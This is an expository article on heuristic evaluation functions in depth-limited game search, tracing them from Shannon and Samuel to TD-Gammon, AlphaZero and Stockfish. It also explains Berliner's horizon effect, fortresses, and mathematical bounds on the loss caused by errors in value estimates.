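# Heuristic evaluation functions in depth-limited search, and how proxy scores mislead about true value

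## Why a search that stops early needs an evaluation function

A heuristic evaluation function estimates how good a situation is without working out what will follow from it. Chess programs, Go programs and many planning systems depend on one because they choose moves by looking ahead and can rarely look far enough to see how things end. Where the search stops, the program scores the situation it has reached, and it uses these scores to choose a move. This usually works very well, but sometimes a score that the choice depends on is wrong, and the program plays a bad move because that move scored best.

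### States, game trees and true value

A state (in board games, a position) is a situation from which someone can choose moves or actions. In chess, it includes more than the placement of the pieces. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the paper most early chess programs drew on, also included whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move.

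A game tree has a branch for every legal move from a position, then for every reply to each of those moves, and so on. One move by one player is a ply, a word that Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces to Arthur Samuel's work on checkers. Search depth is measured in plies, so a White move and Black's reply count as two. The branches end in terminal states, where the game is over and the result is known.

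Every position has a true value, which is the result it leads to if both sides play as well as possible. In a game like chess, with no dice or hidden cards, this value is +1 if White can force a win, −1 if Black can, and 0 if each side can force at least a draw. For a single agent, or where chance plays a part, the true value is the expected return under the best policy. The return is the total reward still to come, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

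A few games have a known formula for the true value of a position, so playing them well takes almost no search. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary and every binary place contains an even number of ones across the piles, the player to move is in a lost position. Otherwise, the position is won. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each place, so the player to move is lost. A machine with this rule plays perfectly by looking one ply ahead and moving to a position that is lost for the opponent whenever one exists.

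Nobody has a rule that gives the true value of every chess position. In principle, a program could instead find the value by building the whole game tree and working backward from the terminal states. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives 10¹²⁰ variations. He wrote that a machine calculating one variation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. That understates the time, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary with the right move for every possible position would need around 10⁴³ entries.

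Clever bookkeeping helps a lot and still doesn't get near the end. Alpha-beta search skips branches that provably cannot affect the final choice. In a tree with $W$ moves at each position and a depth of $D$ plies, the full search visits $W^D$ positions at the bottom, whereas alpha-beta with perfect luck in its move ordering visits

$$W^{\lceil D/2\rceil}+W^{\lfloor D/2\rfloor}-1.$$

Marsland puts $W$ at about 35 for chess. A search of eight plies then examines about 3 million positions instead of more than 2 trillion. A search of eighty plies, the length of a typical game by Shannon's estimate, would still examine about 10⁶² positions.

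### Scoring the positions where the search stops

So the program stops early. A depth-limited search goes a fixed number of plies down, applies an evaluation function $f$ to the positions it finds there, and passes the scores back up. The usual way of passing them up in a two-player game is minimax: take the highest score where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move. With $d$ plies left to search, and with $s_a$ for the position that move $a$ leads to, the backed-up score of a position $s$ is

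$$
V_d(s)=\begin{cases}
z(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal, with known result } z(s)\\
f(s) & \text{if } d=0\\
\max_a V_{d-1}(s_a) & \text{if the program is to move}\\
\min_a V_{d-1}(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move.}
\end{cases}
$$

The second line introduces the problem. In Marsland's description, the search treats each position at the depth limit as though it were terminal and passes its value back. The recursion then handles an estimate in the same way as the known value of a checkmate.

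*The Minimax Heuristic*, a short note on checkers programs, uses a small tree to teach the procedure. The computer can move to position B or C, and its opponent has three replies to each. High scores favour the computer. The last two columns show what happens if the score of 6 under B becomes −13.

| Computer's move | Scores after the three replies | Backed-up score | Scores with one changed | Backed-up score |
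|---|---|---|---|---|
| to B | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4, 5, −13 | −13 |
| to C | 1, 7, −12 | −12 | 1, 7, −12 | −12 |

In the original tree, the computer moves to B. The highest score in the tree is the 7 under C, but minimax assumes that the opponent would pick the −12 instead. It also assumes that the opponent judges positions by the same function, which is often false but usually does little harm. After the change, B is worth −13, so the computer moves to C.

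Suppose the −13 was a mistake and the position's correct score was 6. The computer has given up a guaranteed 4 for a −12 because one of six scores was wrong. Not every error does this. Raising the −12 under C to 100 would change nothing, because the opponent could still choose the reply that scores 1. When it is the opponent's turn, one score that is far too low can make a good move look bad, but a bad move looks good only if all of the opponent's strong replies are scored too high.

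Planning for a single agent has the same shape with no opponent in it. The agent looks $h$ steps ahead, adds up the rewards it would collect on the way, and adds an estimate $\hat V$ of the state it would then be in:

$$\max_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}+\gamma^h\,\hat V(s_h)\right]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. For example, a driver choosing between two ways home might plan only one leg ahead. The highway leg takes 15 minutes and leaves an estimated 15 to go, while the back road leg takes 10 minutes and leaves an estimated 25. The driver picks the highway because its total is 30 minutes rather than 35. If the stretch after the highway actually takes 23 minutes and the other estimate is right, the back road would have been 3 minutes faster, even though the driver knew the exact time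 of both first legs. Planning further ahead replaces more of the estimate with actual times, and a plan that runs all the way home needs no estimate.

### How evaluation functions are made

The oldest method is to write one down. Shannon's example for chess adds up features of the position, each multiplied by a weight:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(P)={}&200\,\Delta_{\text{king}}+9\,\Delta_{\text{queen}}+5\,\Delta_{\text{rook}}+3\,(\Delta_{\text{bishop}}+\Delta_{\text{knight}})+\Delta_{\text{pawn}}\\
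&-0.5\,(\Delta_{\text{doubled}}+\Delta_{\text{backward}}+\Delta_{\text{isolated}})+0.1\,\Delta_{\text{mobility}}+\dots
\end{aligned}
$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's. The first line counts pieces. The second counts doubled, backward and isolated pawns, then mobility, which is the number of legal moves. If White is a bishop ahead, Black has two extra pawns and four more legal moves, and all else is equal, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.4 = 0.6 in White's favour. The king's weight of 200 is included so that the sum accounts for checkmate, and any number larger than everything else combined would work.

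Shannon called the two smaller weights rough estimates and granted that principles like these have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that any of them probably has counterexamples. He also saw that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for exactly one ply, and a program that evaluates the position at that point is off by nine points. Shannon proposed extending forcing lines until the captures and checks run out. This handles the crudest case of what chess programmers later called the horizon effect, an error caused by a decisive event just beyond the depth limit.

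Shannon deliberately let his sum vary over a more or less continuous range, although the true value of a chess position can only be +1, 0 or −1. A queen advantage and a pawn advantage may both be theoretical wins, but a player who can make mistakes would much rather be a queen up.

Shannon thought that a program might adjust its own weights according to the results of its games, though he found the methods proposed so far impractical. Within a decade, Samuel had built a program that did this, which he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). In checkers, a player wins by leaving the opponent unable to move. Samuel's program could not search that far ahead, so it scored positions by the balance of pieces, and then by finer positional features when the balance of pieces didn't settle the matter. The score was again a weighted sum, using 16 terms at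 a time from a list of 38, along with a term for piece advantage that Samuel fixed himself.

Under the learning rule, the program scored each position it met in play, then on its next turn searched ahead from the new position to get a backed-up score. Samuel called the difference between the two scores delta. A positive delta meant that the earlier score had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight toward the terms that had counted in its favour and away from those that had counted against it. A negative delta did the reverse. Samuel reasoned that the further ahead a program looks, the less the quality of its scoring matters, so the backed-up score should be the better of the two, but later mathematical work found trees in which it is not.

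In a first run of 28 games, some fairly good amateurs who played the program partway through found it "tricky but beatable". By the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player, but its learning had been erratic and it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

Two of Samuel's side remarks matter more here than his results. He noted that if the sign of the fixed piece-advantage term were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces and learning would only make it better at losing them, because learning improves play toward whatever the fixed term rewards. In a footnote, Samuel also admitted a logical gap in his method. A program that only makes its earlier scores agree with its later ones could succeed by scoring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He relied on the fixed piece-advantage term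 to prevent this. The term makes the useless solution less likely, but in principle the adjustable weights could still cancel it out.

Temporal-difference learning closes that gap by tying the estimates to real outcomes. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the simplest version of the update. After moving from state $S_t$ to state $S_{t+1}$ and receiving reward $R_{t+1}$, change the estimate for the earlier state by

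$$V(S_t)\leftarrow V(S_t)+\alpha\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t)\right].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. The chapter's example is also a drive home. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10, so the earlier estimate should have been 20. The error is 5, and with $\alpha=1/2$ the estimate rises from 15 to 17.5 while the driver is still behind the truck. The alternative is to wait until the driver gets home, 23 minutes after leaving the highway, and then move the estimate from 15 to 19. Unlike Samuel's method, both tie the estimate to real outcomes, because the updates use actual minutes and the terminal state, arriving home, has a fixed value of zero.

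Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used this kind of update to train a neural network in the early 1990s. The network started with random weights. After about 300,000 games against itself, the first version played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, which people had built using extensive backgammon knowledge.

DeepMind's AlphaZero took the idea much further. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a single number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) points out that $v$ can be viewed as an evaluation function, and a network that computes one is called a value network. AlphaZero uses its network inside Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many simulated lines of play from the current position and spends more of them on moves that have done well so far or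 that the network rates highly. When a line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network scores it, and the search averages that score into its record for every move along the line. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the learned value as standing in where "we cannot afford to rollout to termination", which is the same problem Shannon faced.

Training runs in a loop, and here the results of the search become training data. At each turn the search has tried each move $a$ some number of times, $n_a$. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) defines the resulting move probabilities $p_a$ by

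$$p_a\propto n_a^{1/\tau},\qquad \text{scaled so that they add up to 1.}$$

With visits of 60, 30 and 10 and $\tau=1$, the three moves get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the most-visited move. The program picks its move from these probabilities and stores them with the position. When the game ends, it attaches the final result $z$ to every position in the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how training then moves the network's move probabilities toward those of the search and $v$ toward $z$. The updated network plays the next games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that, because the program searches before each move, the new games are slightly better than the ones the network has been learning from.

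So the search trains the move probabilities directly and the value only indirectly, through the better games it produces. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves play as long as the value estimates are accurate enough, and good value data are scarce because a whole game yields a move target at every turn but only one result. The network learns to predict the result when AlphaZero plays both sides, which is the true value only if AlphaZero plays perfectly. It has no results to learn from in positions that those games never reach.

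Most strong chess engines now follow one of two designs. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search and since August 2020 has scored positions with a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu proposed for Japanese chess in 2018. The design lets the program quickly update the network's calculation after each move, which matters when it has millions of positions to score. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero, using a much larger network and scoring far fewer positions per move. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero's division of labour as papers from a few years earlier did, with one output guiding the search and the other scoring the positions where it stops. Networks have replaced handwritten sums like Shannon's, but a search that stops early still relies on an estimate of a position's value.

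### What a score has to get right

An evaluation function can give very inaccurate values and still produce perfect moves, because minimax uses only the order of the scores. If $\varphi$ is any strictly increasing function, then $\max(\varphi(x),\varphi(y))=\varphi(\max(x,y))$, and the same holds for the minimum, so applying $\varphi$ to every score in the tree doesn't change the choice of move. If we replace each of the six scores in the checkers example with its rank from lowest to highest, move B gives 3, 4 and 5, and move C gives 2, 6 and 1. The backed-up scores are 3 and 1, so the computer still moves to B.

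In games with chance, the distances between scores matter as well as their order, because the search has to average the scores. Suppose one move in a dice game leads to a position that scores 5, and another leads with equal odds to a position that scores 0 or one that scores 8. The second move averages 4, so the program chooses the first. If the best position scored 12 instead of 8, the order of the three positions would be the same, but the second move would average 6 and the program would choose it instead. The only changes that are sure to leave the program's choices the same are multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding the same constant to all of them.

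This stricter requirement applies to backgammon because of its dice. It also applies to AlphaZero's chess, which has no dice, because Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores it collects. This is one good reason to train a value network to predict game results, where a score of 0.5 has a definite meaning, instead of using any scale that ranks positions correctly.

Evaluation errors usually rank some bad positions above some good ones, rather than just stretching the scale of scores. A search looks through thousands or millions of positions for high scores, so an evaluation function that is accurate on average over positions from ordinary games may not be accurate on the high-scoring positions the search selects.

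That problem is much older than computer chess. A proxy is a measurable score that someone uses in place of the quantity that matters. Piece advantage is a proxy for winning at checkers, and every evaluation function is a proxy for true value. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The law covers several kinds of failure with different causes, but in all of them someone selects for a high score and gets less of the quantity that matters than the score indicated.

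A search selects in this way, and it selects more strongly when it looks deeper, compares more candidates or trains for longer against the same score. Shannon and Samuel both expected extra searching to help, and the record of chess programs largely supports their expectation. But the −13 in the checkers tree shows how extra searching can hurt, because a program that had looked at fewer replies might never have reached that bad score. The question is when stronger selection by the score raises the true value of the program's choice and when it lowers it.

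## Analysed positions: how the depth limit misleads a program

Wrong scores caused by a depth limit are systematic, unlike the accidental one in the checkers tree. Chess players have shown how they arise by analysing single positions move by move.

Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess who became a computer scientist, named the problem the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He attributed it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that ends the search. Other researchers had noticed examples since at least 1952, but nobody had catalogued them. Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), explains that anything the evaluation function cannot detect in the last position of a line does not exist as far as the program is concerned.

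### A loss pushed past the limit

Suppose a program searches four plies and has a bishop, worth 3, that it cannot save. The opponent needs one move to attack the bishop with a pawn and another to capture it. If the program makes a quiet move, the capture comes on the fourth ply and the line scores −3. But the program can instead push a pawn to attack a knight. The opponent's best reply is to take that pawn. The push and the reply use two plies, so the search stops just before the opponent captures the bishop.

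| Ply 1 (program) | Ply 2 (opponent) | Ply 3 (program) | Ply 4 (opponent) | Score at the limit | Score after the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Attacks the bishop | Any move | Takes the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| Pawn sacrifice | Takes the pawn | Any move | Attacks the bishop | −1 | −4 |

The program sacrifices the pawn because −1 is better than −3, and it ends up at −4. The evaluation function counts the pieces correctly in both lines. Every first move that leaves the capture within four plies scores −3 or worse, and only a move that delays the capture past that limit can score higher. Because the search picks the highest score, it chooses the move that puts the loss outside the search.

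After the opponent takes the pawn, the bishop is still in danger and the program faces the same choice again. In his UC Irvine lecture notes *Which nodes to search?* (1997), David Eppstein describes a program that searches seven plies and has trapped its own knight in a corner. It gives up one pawn after another until the lost pawns are worth more than the knight, and then it loses the knight as well.

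Searching deeper can cure this, and some arithmetic shows when. Say the loss is worth $L$ and comes on ply $m$, and each delay costs $c$ and takes two plies. A search of $d \ge m$ plies then needs

$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{d-m}{2}\right\rfloor+1$$

delays to push the loss out of range. If the position offers that many, the search prefers them whenever $kc<L$. In the bishop example, a four-ply search needs to give up one pawn and a six-ply search needs two, so both go wrong. An eight-ply search would need three pawns, which cost as much as the bishop, so it has nothing to gain by delaying.

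Searching deeper fixes the problem much more slowly when the delaying moves give up little compared with the loss they postpone, and any sacrifice is small compared with checkmate. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on AlphaZero, includes a position that most engines struggle with because Black has many moves that delay mate, though a human can see that none of them prevent it.

Stockfish has the same difficulty in a position from *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Black threatens mate, and every check White can give loses the queen or a rook. At depth 12, Stockfish put Black 6.37 pawns ahead. At depth 18, it found a forced mate for Black in eight moves (fifteen plies). Black was winning either way, so the shallower score would probably have done no harm in a game. But the paper used depth-12 scores as its reference for testing six language models. Two of the models gave scores that amounted to mate,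 which looked wrong against the reference although they agreed with the deeper search.

### Playing out the captures

The modern form of Shannon's proposal to play out captures and checks is quiescence search, which takes over from the main search at the depth limit:

1. The program scores the position with its evaluation function $f$.
2. The side to move may stop there and accept that score.
3. It may also try to do better with a tactical move. Netlib's *Quiescence Searching* lists pawn promotions, most captures, some checks and some threats to promote.
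4. After each tactical move, the other side gets the same choice. A line ends when a side stops or has no tactical moves left.
5. The scores pass back up by minimax, with the option to stop counted as one more move.

If $T(s)$ is the set of tactical moves in position $s$, the result is

$$
Q(s)=\begin{cases}
\max\bigl(f(s),\ \max_{a\in T(s)} Q(s_a)\bigr) & \text{if the program is to move}\\
\min\bigl(f(s),\ \min_{a\in T(s)} Q(s_a)\bigr) & \text{if the opponent is to move.}
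\end{cases}
$$

Berliner's simplest position shows the error that quiescence search corrects. White is a rook behind, at −5, and can equalise the material by taking a rook with the queen, but Black can then capture the queen. A one-ply search without quiescence scores White's capture at 0 and plays it. With quiescence, Black can either leave the score at 0 or take the queen, which lowers it to −9. White's capture therefore scores −9, and White plays something else.

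The option to stop matters because players don't have to capture. Suppose the material is level and the opponent's only capture is queen takes pawn, after which the program takes the queen and is ahead by 8. If the search forced the opponent to capture, the program would score this level position at +8. With the option to stop, the score is min(0, 8) = 0.

Stopping assumes that the side to move has some quiet move that keeps the score where it is, which isn't always true. If two of its pieces are under attack and it can save only one, the score still counts both because the search stops before the opponent can capture one. The assumption also fails in zugzwang, where a player would like to pass but has to move. University of Vermont's *The horizon problem* gives an example from a 1971 game between Bobby Fischer and Mark Taimanov. Taimanov's king was the only piece protecting his knight, so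 moving the king lost the knight, and moving the knight let a pawn through.

Engines still rely on quiescence search. *Quiescent Search* (2026) quotes a comment from one engine's source code, where the stated reason for the search is to fight the horizon effect. But a quiescence search that tries only captures fails on Berliner's main example. Friedel (2020) goes through the example move by move in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 magazine article.

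White's bishop is under attack from a pawn. It can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it there by advancing another pawn to c4. A three-ply search followed by captures finds that this loses the bishop. It also finds a line in which White first pushes a pawn to e5, attacking a knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats to b3, and the three plies are used up. The quiescence search considers only captures, so it misses Black's move to c4, and White appears to have saved the bishop for a pawn. On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

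According to Berliner, the program runs two searches with different rules for which moves to consider. Sometimes it can reorder its moves so that a problem the main search would handle correctly is left to the quiescence search, which gets it wrong. If the wrong answer has a better score, the program chooses that move order.

As a remedy, Berliner used the same rules throughout and let each line end naturally instead of at a fixed depth. His program CAPS-II followed only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position and regularly reached ten plies, while the best programs of the time reached five. It solved some deep tactical problems that those programs could not, but missed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved. It also did not play a good complete game.

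### Gains taken too early

All of these are cases of the negative horizon effect, in which a program makes useless moves to put off something it cannot avoid. Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, which he thought other researchers had largely overlooked. Here the program takes an advantage too early because the better way of getting it requires more moves than the search can look ahead.

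In one of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search finds that advancing the pawn forces Black to give up a knight for it, so the program advances it to win material. White then has to win the ending with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. Two quiet bishop moves, which Black could not prevent, would have forced the pawn through to queen without letting Black give up the knight for it. Berliner compared the pawn to money in the bank, which nobody should spend before considering how to spend it.

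In another position, White would like to have a knight in the centre, but Black can drive it away with a pawn move as soon as it arrives. With a five-ply search, the program chooses a line that first exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks. The knight then arrives on the fifth ply, and the search stops before Black can reply. The program therefore makes the first exchange, which is irreversible, even though the knight can't stay in the centre.

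Berliner blamed the knight move on the search, since only the timing made the square look safe. He did not blame the search for the pawn decision, because even a five-ply search couldn't be expected to find the better plan. To choose correctly there, the program would have to take into account that a gain it has found may be available later in a better form.

### Extending some lines

Most programmers kept the fixed depth and searched selected lines further. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program extended each new best line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. In the position with the trapped bishop, the extra plies show that Black's pawn still advances to c4, so the program doesn't give up its own pawn. Berliner pointed out that two plies can only expose a threat that takes one move to carry out, so the program still makes the same mistake when the threat takes two moves.

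Other extensions depend on the moves in a line. After a capture, the next few moves are likely to change the score, so a program can search further there. Too many extensions could make the search endless, and Eppstein's notes give a way to prevent this. The program counts each ply as 24 units and gives back fewer than 24 for an interesting move, so every move uses at least one unit and every line ends. If the program gives back 12 units for a capture, a four-ply budget of 96 units covers a line of eight captures.

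A singular extension searches further when one move is much better than all the alternatives. This helps with long forced sequences, in which each side has only one reasonable move and a fixed limit could stop the search halfway. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, or its predecessors used this method. The notes also describe conspiracy numbers, which count how many scores would have to change before the program chose a different move. A program that uses them searches further below the few scores its decision depends on. In the checkers tree, the decision depended on one score.

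None of these methods removes the horizon. Each has a rule for where to stop searching, and a delay or quiet threat that the rule doesn't cover can still push a loss past the new limit. In practice, though, a delay has to be longer or less obvious than before to mislead a program.

### Fortresses

In all the cases so far, a deep enough search would find the decisive event beyond the limit. In a fortress, by contrast, one side is far ahead in material but cannot break through against correct defence. The position is therefore a draw, but for a very long time nothing happens that would change the score.

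*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) discusses a position in which White can take the black queen with a knight, as all the leading programs did. Black recaptures, and after a few pawn moves White has a queen against a bishop but no way through Black's pawns. White could have won by leaving the black queen alone and bringing the king and knight around to capture a pawn. Once the fortress is complete, Rybka, one of the strongest programs of the time, evaluates White as between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns ahead at every depth from 2 to 20 plies.

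The extra plies change nothing because minimax always returns one of the scores at the bottom of the tree. If White is far ahead in material in every position the search reaches, every score is close to 6.8, and so is the backed-up score. The search would return a different score only if it reached a draw. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, but that takes 100 plies, and White can restart the count by moving a pawn. The function counts the material correctly, but it has no term for whether White can break through.

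Guid and Bratko proposed using flat scores as a warning, since the score of a won position normally rises as the search gets deeper. They tested this with two programs on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual, and in all of them the scores stopped changing much after some depth. This doesn't establish how often the warning would be false, and their paper includes a case where it would be. An older version of Rybka gave the same score, 4.92, to every won position with king and rook against king when it searched four or more plies. The scores therefore couldn't guide it towards mate, and from positions where mate takes 16 moves, a ten-ply search failed to mate within the fifty-move limit in 19 of 100 games. At two plies its scores still rose as it got closer to mate, and it won every game from randomly chosen positions.

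They also analysed a position that looks like a fortress but isn't one. White wins by sacrificing two of its three remaining pawns. Rybka, with its normal settings, did not recommend the winning move even at 30 plies. When they had it calculate an exact score for every move, instead of skipping moves that looked inferior, it preferred the sacrifice at 17 plies.

Neural networks did not solve the problem at first. *Achilles heel of Chess engines* (2018), a post on the Leela Chess Zero blog, called fortresses the biggest weakness of chess engines and said Leela handled them no better than older programs. It included a guess that traditional engines would need to search 80 plies or more, but expressed hope that networks would learn to recognise fortresses with more training.

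That hope has partly come true. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a game in which Leela, using a newer kind of network that they had trained, built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish scored one position from the game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. Without any search, the largest network in the paper gave the same position a 76% probability of a draw and put 93% of its move probability on the only move that held the draw. This is only one position, and they chose it to show what their network could do.

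Stockfish's main evaluation was also a neural network, so replacing a handwritten formula with a network isn't enough by itself. Stockfish's network is much smaller than Leela's and may lack the capacity to represent a feature that rarely matters.

Stockfish's developers report that version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". They partly credit a method that adjusts scores during a search according to patterns the search has found. They give no figures for the improvement, and the release notes for Stockfish 19 don't mention fortresses.

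### How people beat the older programs

Human players learned to cause the horizon effect on purpose. Friedel played White in one such position against a popular chess computer of 1983, set to a low level. Black's knight was stuck in the corner next to White's king, but Black had enough pawns to win without it. Taking the knight would lose, because Black's king would advance and the pawns would decide the game, so Friedel moved his king away and left the knight in danger.

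The computer considered the winning king move, found that White could then capture the knight, and gave up a pawn to delay the capture. Friedel took the pawn, then moved his bishop out of the king's reach. Otherwise the computer could have delayed the capture again by attacking the bishop with its king, which happened to be a winning move. Instead it gave up another pawn, and the game was a draw. If Friedel had taken the knight at the start, the computer would have had no knight to save and would have won.

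Slow plans also worked against the older programs. CHESS 4.7, the strongest program of 1978, examined about 3,000 positions a second according to the Leela Chess Zero post, or about 540,000 in three minutes. With 35 legal moves in each position and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta needs about 86,000 positions to search six plies and 1.5 million to search seven. An attack that takes twelve plies to win anything would not affect such a program's scores until the attack was well under way. Players therefore aimed for closed positions, in which pawns block each other and plans take a long time. The older programs moved their pieces back and forth there, and a patient opponent could get them to make their own positions worse.

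An endgame in Berliner's thesis shows the same weakness when the program has a winning plan available. White can win by walking the king around the edge of the board to attack Black's undefended pawns. Programs of the time would search five plies and find no gain. They would then move the king to the most central square, because the evaluation function rewarded that, and have to move it away again on the next turn.

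Playing this way did not always work. Kasparov tried it against Deep Blue in 1997 and lost the match. By 2018, according to the Leela post, engines still shuffled their pieces in closed positions, but people could no longer trick them into damaging their own game. Researchers have since trained programs to find such weaknesses in strong Go programs.

### Berliner's forecast

Berliner argued from his positions that nobody could extend the leading programs of 1973 to master level, because a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game and those programs reached about five. The programs had also made almost no progress against human players in five years. Yet Ken Thompson's Belle, which also used a fixed-depth alpha-beta search, earned a US master title in 1982.

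Berliner's analysis of the positions was still correct, and anyone with a chessboard can check it. The positions show how a depth limit can make a program choose a losing move. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary games, because Berliner chose them to display the effect. Friedel likewise picked a position that would trigger it, and Guid and Bratko took their fortresses from a manual. Berliner wrote that programmers rarely noticed the gap in Greenblatt's two-ply extension, because threats that take two moves seldom decided games at their programs' level. Estimating how much the horizon weakens a program's play requires comparing its choices at different depths across a large sample of positions from ordinary games.

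## Mathematical results: what an error in the score costs

If an evaluation function's error never exceeds a known amount, we can prove a limit on how much an agent loses by relying on it, without testing any sample of positions. Because the limit has to hold for the worst possible task, it usually overstates the loss by a lot. But its derivation shows how searching deeper reduces the effect of an error, and under what conditions.

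### The bound for one step and for many

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, studied an agent that looks one step ahead. It adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted score of the next state and takes the action with the highest total. Let $V^*(s)$ be the true value of a state $s$ and $\hat V(s)$ its score, and assume the two never differ by more than $e$. The loss $L(s)$ is the return the agent gives up, starting from $s$, by acting on the scores instead of following the best policy.

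1. Take the state $z$ where the loss is largest. Call the best action there $a$ and the agent's choice $b$.
2. The agent chose $b$ because it scored at least as high as $a$. The scores of the next states are off by at most $e$ each way, and the discount multiplies them by $\gamma$. So $b$, followed by perfect play, is worth at most $2\gamma e$ less than $a$.
3. The agent won't play perfectly after $b$. But its later loss is at most $L(z)$, the largest there is, and it comes one step later, so it counts for at most $\gamma L(z)$.
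4. Therefore $L(z)\le 2\gamma e+\gamma L(z)$, which rearranges to $L(z)\le \dfrac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$.

Looking further ahead amounts to using a better evaluation function. When the agent backs up scores by one step, it takes a maximum over totals that are each off by at most $\gamma e$, so the backed-up score is also off by at most $\gamma e$. After $h-1$ such steps the largest possible error is $\gamma^{h-1}e$. An agent with $h$-step lookahead chooses by those backed-up scores, so its loss is at most

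$$L\le\frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=1$, the bound is 18 for one step of lookahead, about 11.8 for five and about 2.4 for twenty. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total return is at most 10, so the bound is uninformative for fewer than seven steps.

Two badly placed errors can produce a loss close to the bound. For example, suppose an agent plans five steps ahead with $\gamma=0.9$. It can walk down a corridor with no reward or penalty, reaching a room on the fourth step and going outside on the fifth, after which nothing happens. Waiting at the start of the corridor gives a reward of −1.1 per step. Every state has a true value of 0, because the agent can always choose to walk. The evaluation function wrongly scores the room at +1 and the outside at −1.

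If the agent sets off now, its five steps end outside, for a total of −0.59. If it waits once and then walks, they end in the room, for −1.1 + 0.59 = −0.51, so it waits. It faces the same choice at every later step and keeps waiting forever, losing 1.1 each time. The total loss is 11, against a bound of 11.8. With six-step lookahead, it would have to wait twice to end in the room, and the penalty for waiting would outweigh the better final score, so it would set off at once. The chess programs with the horizon effect made a similar mistake when they accepted a loss to delay, because of how the delay changed the position at the depth limit.

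The agent loses this much because it makes a new plan after every step. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound for lookahead with $1-\gamma^h$ in the denominator instead of $1-\gamma$. With five steps and no other errors, the bound is 2.9 instead of 11.8. The smaller bound holds for an agent that carries out all five steps of a plan before making another. Such an agent would wait once, walk to the room and lose 1.1. The bound does not hold for the agent that replans after every step and waits forever.

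Errors can build up further when a program keeps learning from its own play. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on planning with learned values, cites a classical bound for a program that repeatedly estimates the value of its current policy and switches to the policy that looks best. If each estimate is off by at most $e$, the loss eventually stays within $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 180 for the same numbers.

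Nobody can measure $e$ directly, since that would require the true values. Singh and Yee point to a substitute, $d$, which is the largest difference between any state's score and the score backed up from one step ahead. Samuel's checkers program made much the same comparison. The error $e$ is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, so if $\gamma=0.9$ and one step of lookahead never changes a score by more than 0.1, the scores are within 1 of the true values. In a large task, though, nobody can check every state to find $d$ either.

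They also warn that a policy with a small loss can still fail completely. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, the best policy is worth $0.9^{49}$ at the start, or about 0.006, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only 0.006.

### Games without discounting

In chess, a win in sixty moves is worth as much as a win in six, so $\gamma=1$. The denominator of the bound is then zero and the bound is infinite. Searching deeper doesn't shrink the numerator either, because $\gamma^h$ stays at 1. An error of $e$ at the bottom of the tree can therefore reach the top at full size from any depth short of the end of the game, as it did when Rybka scored the fortress.

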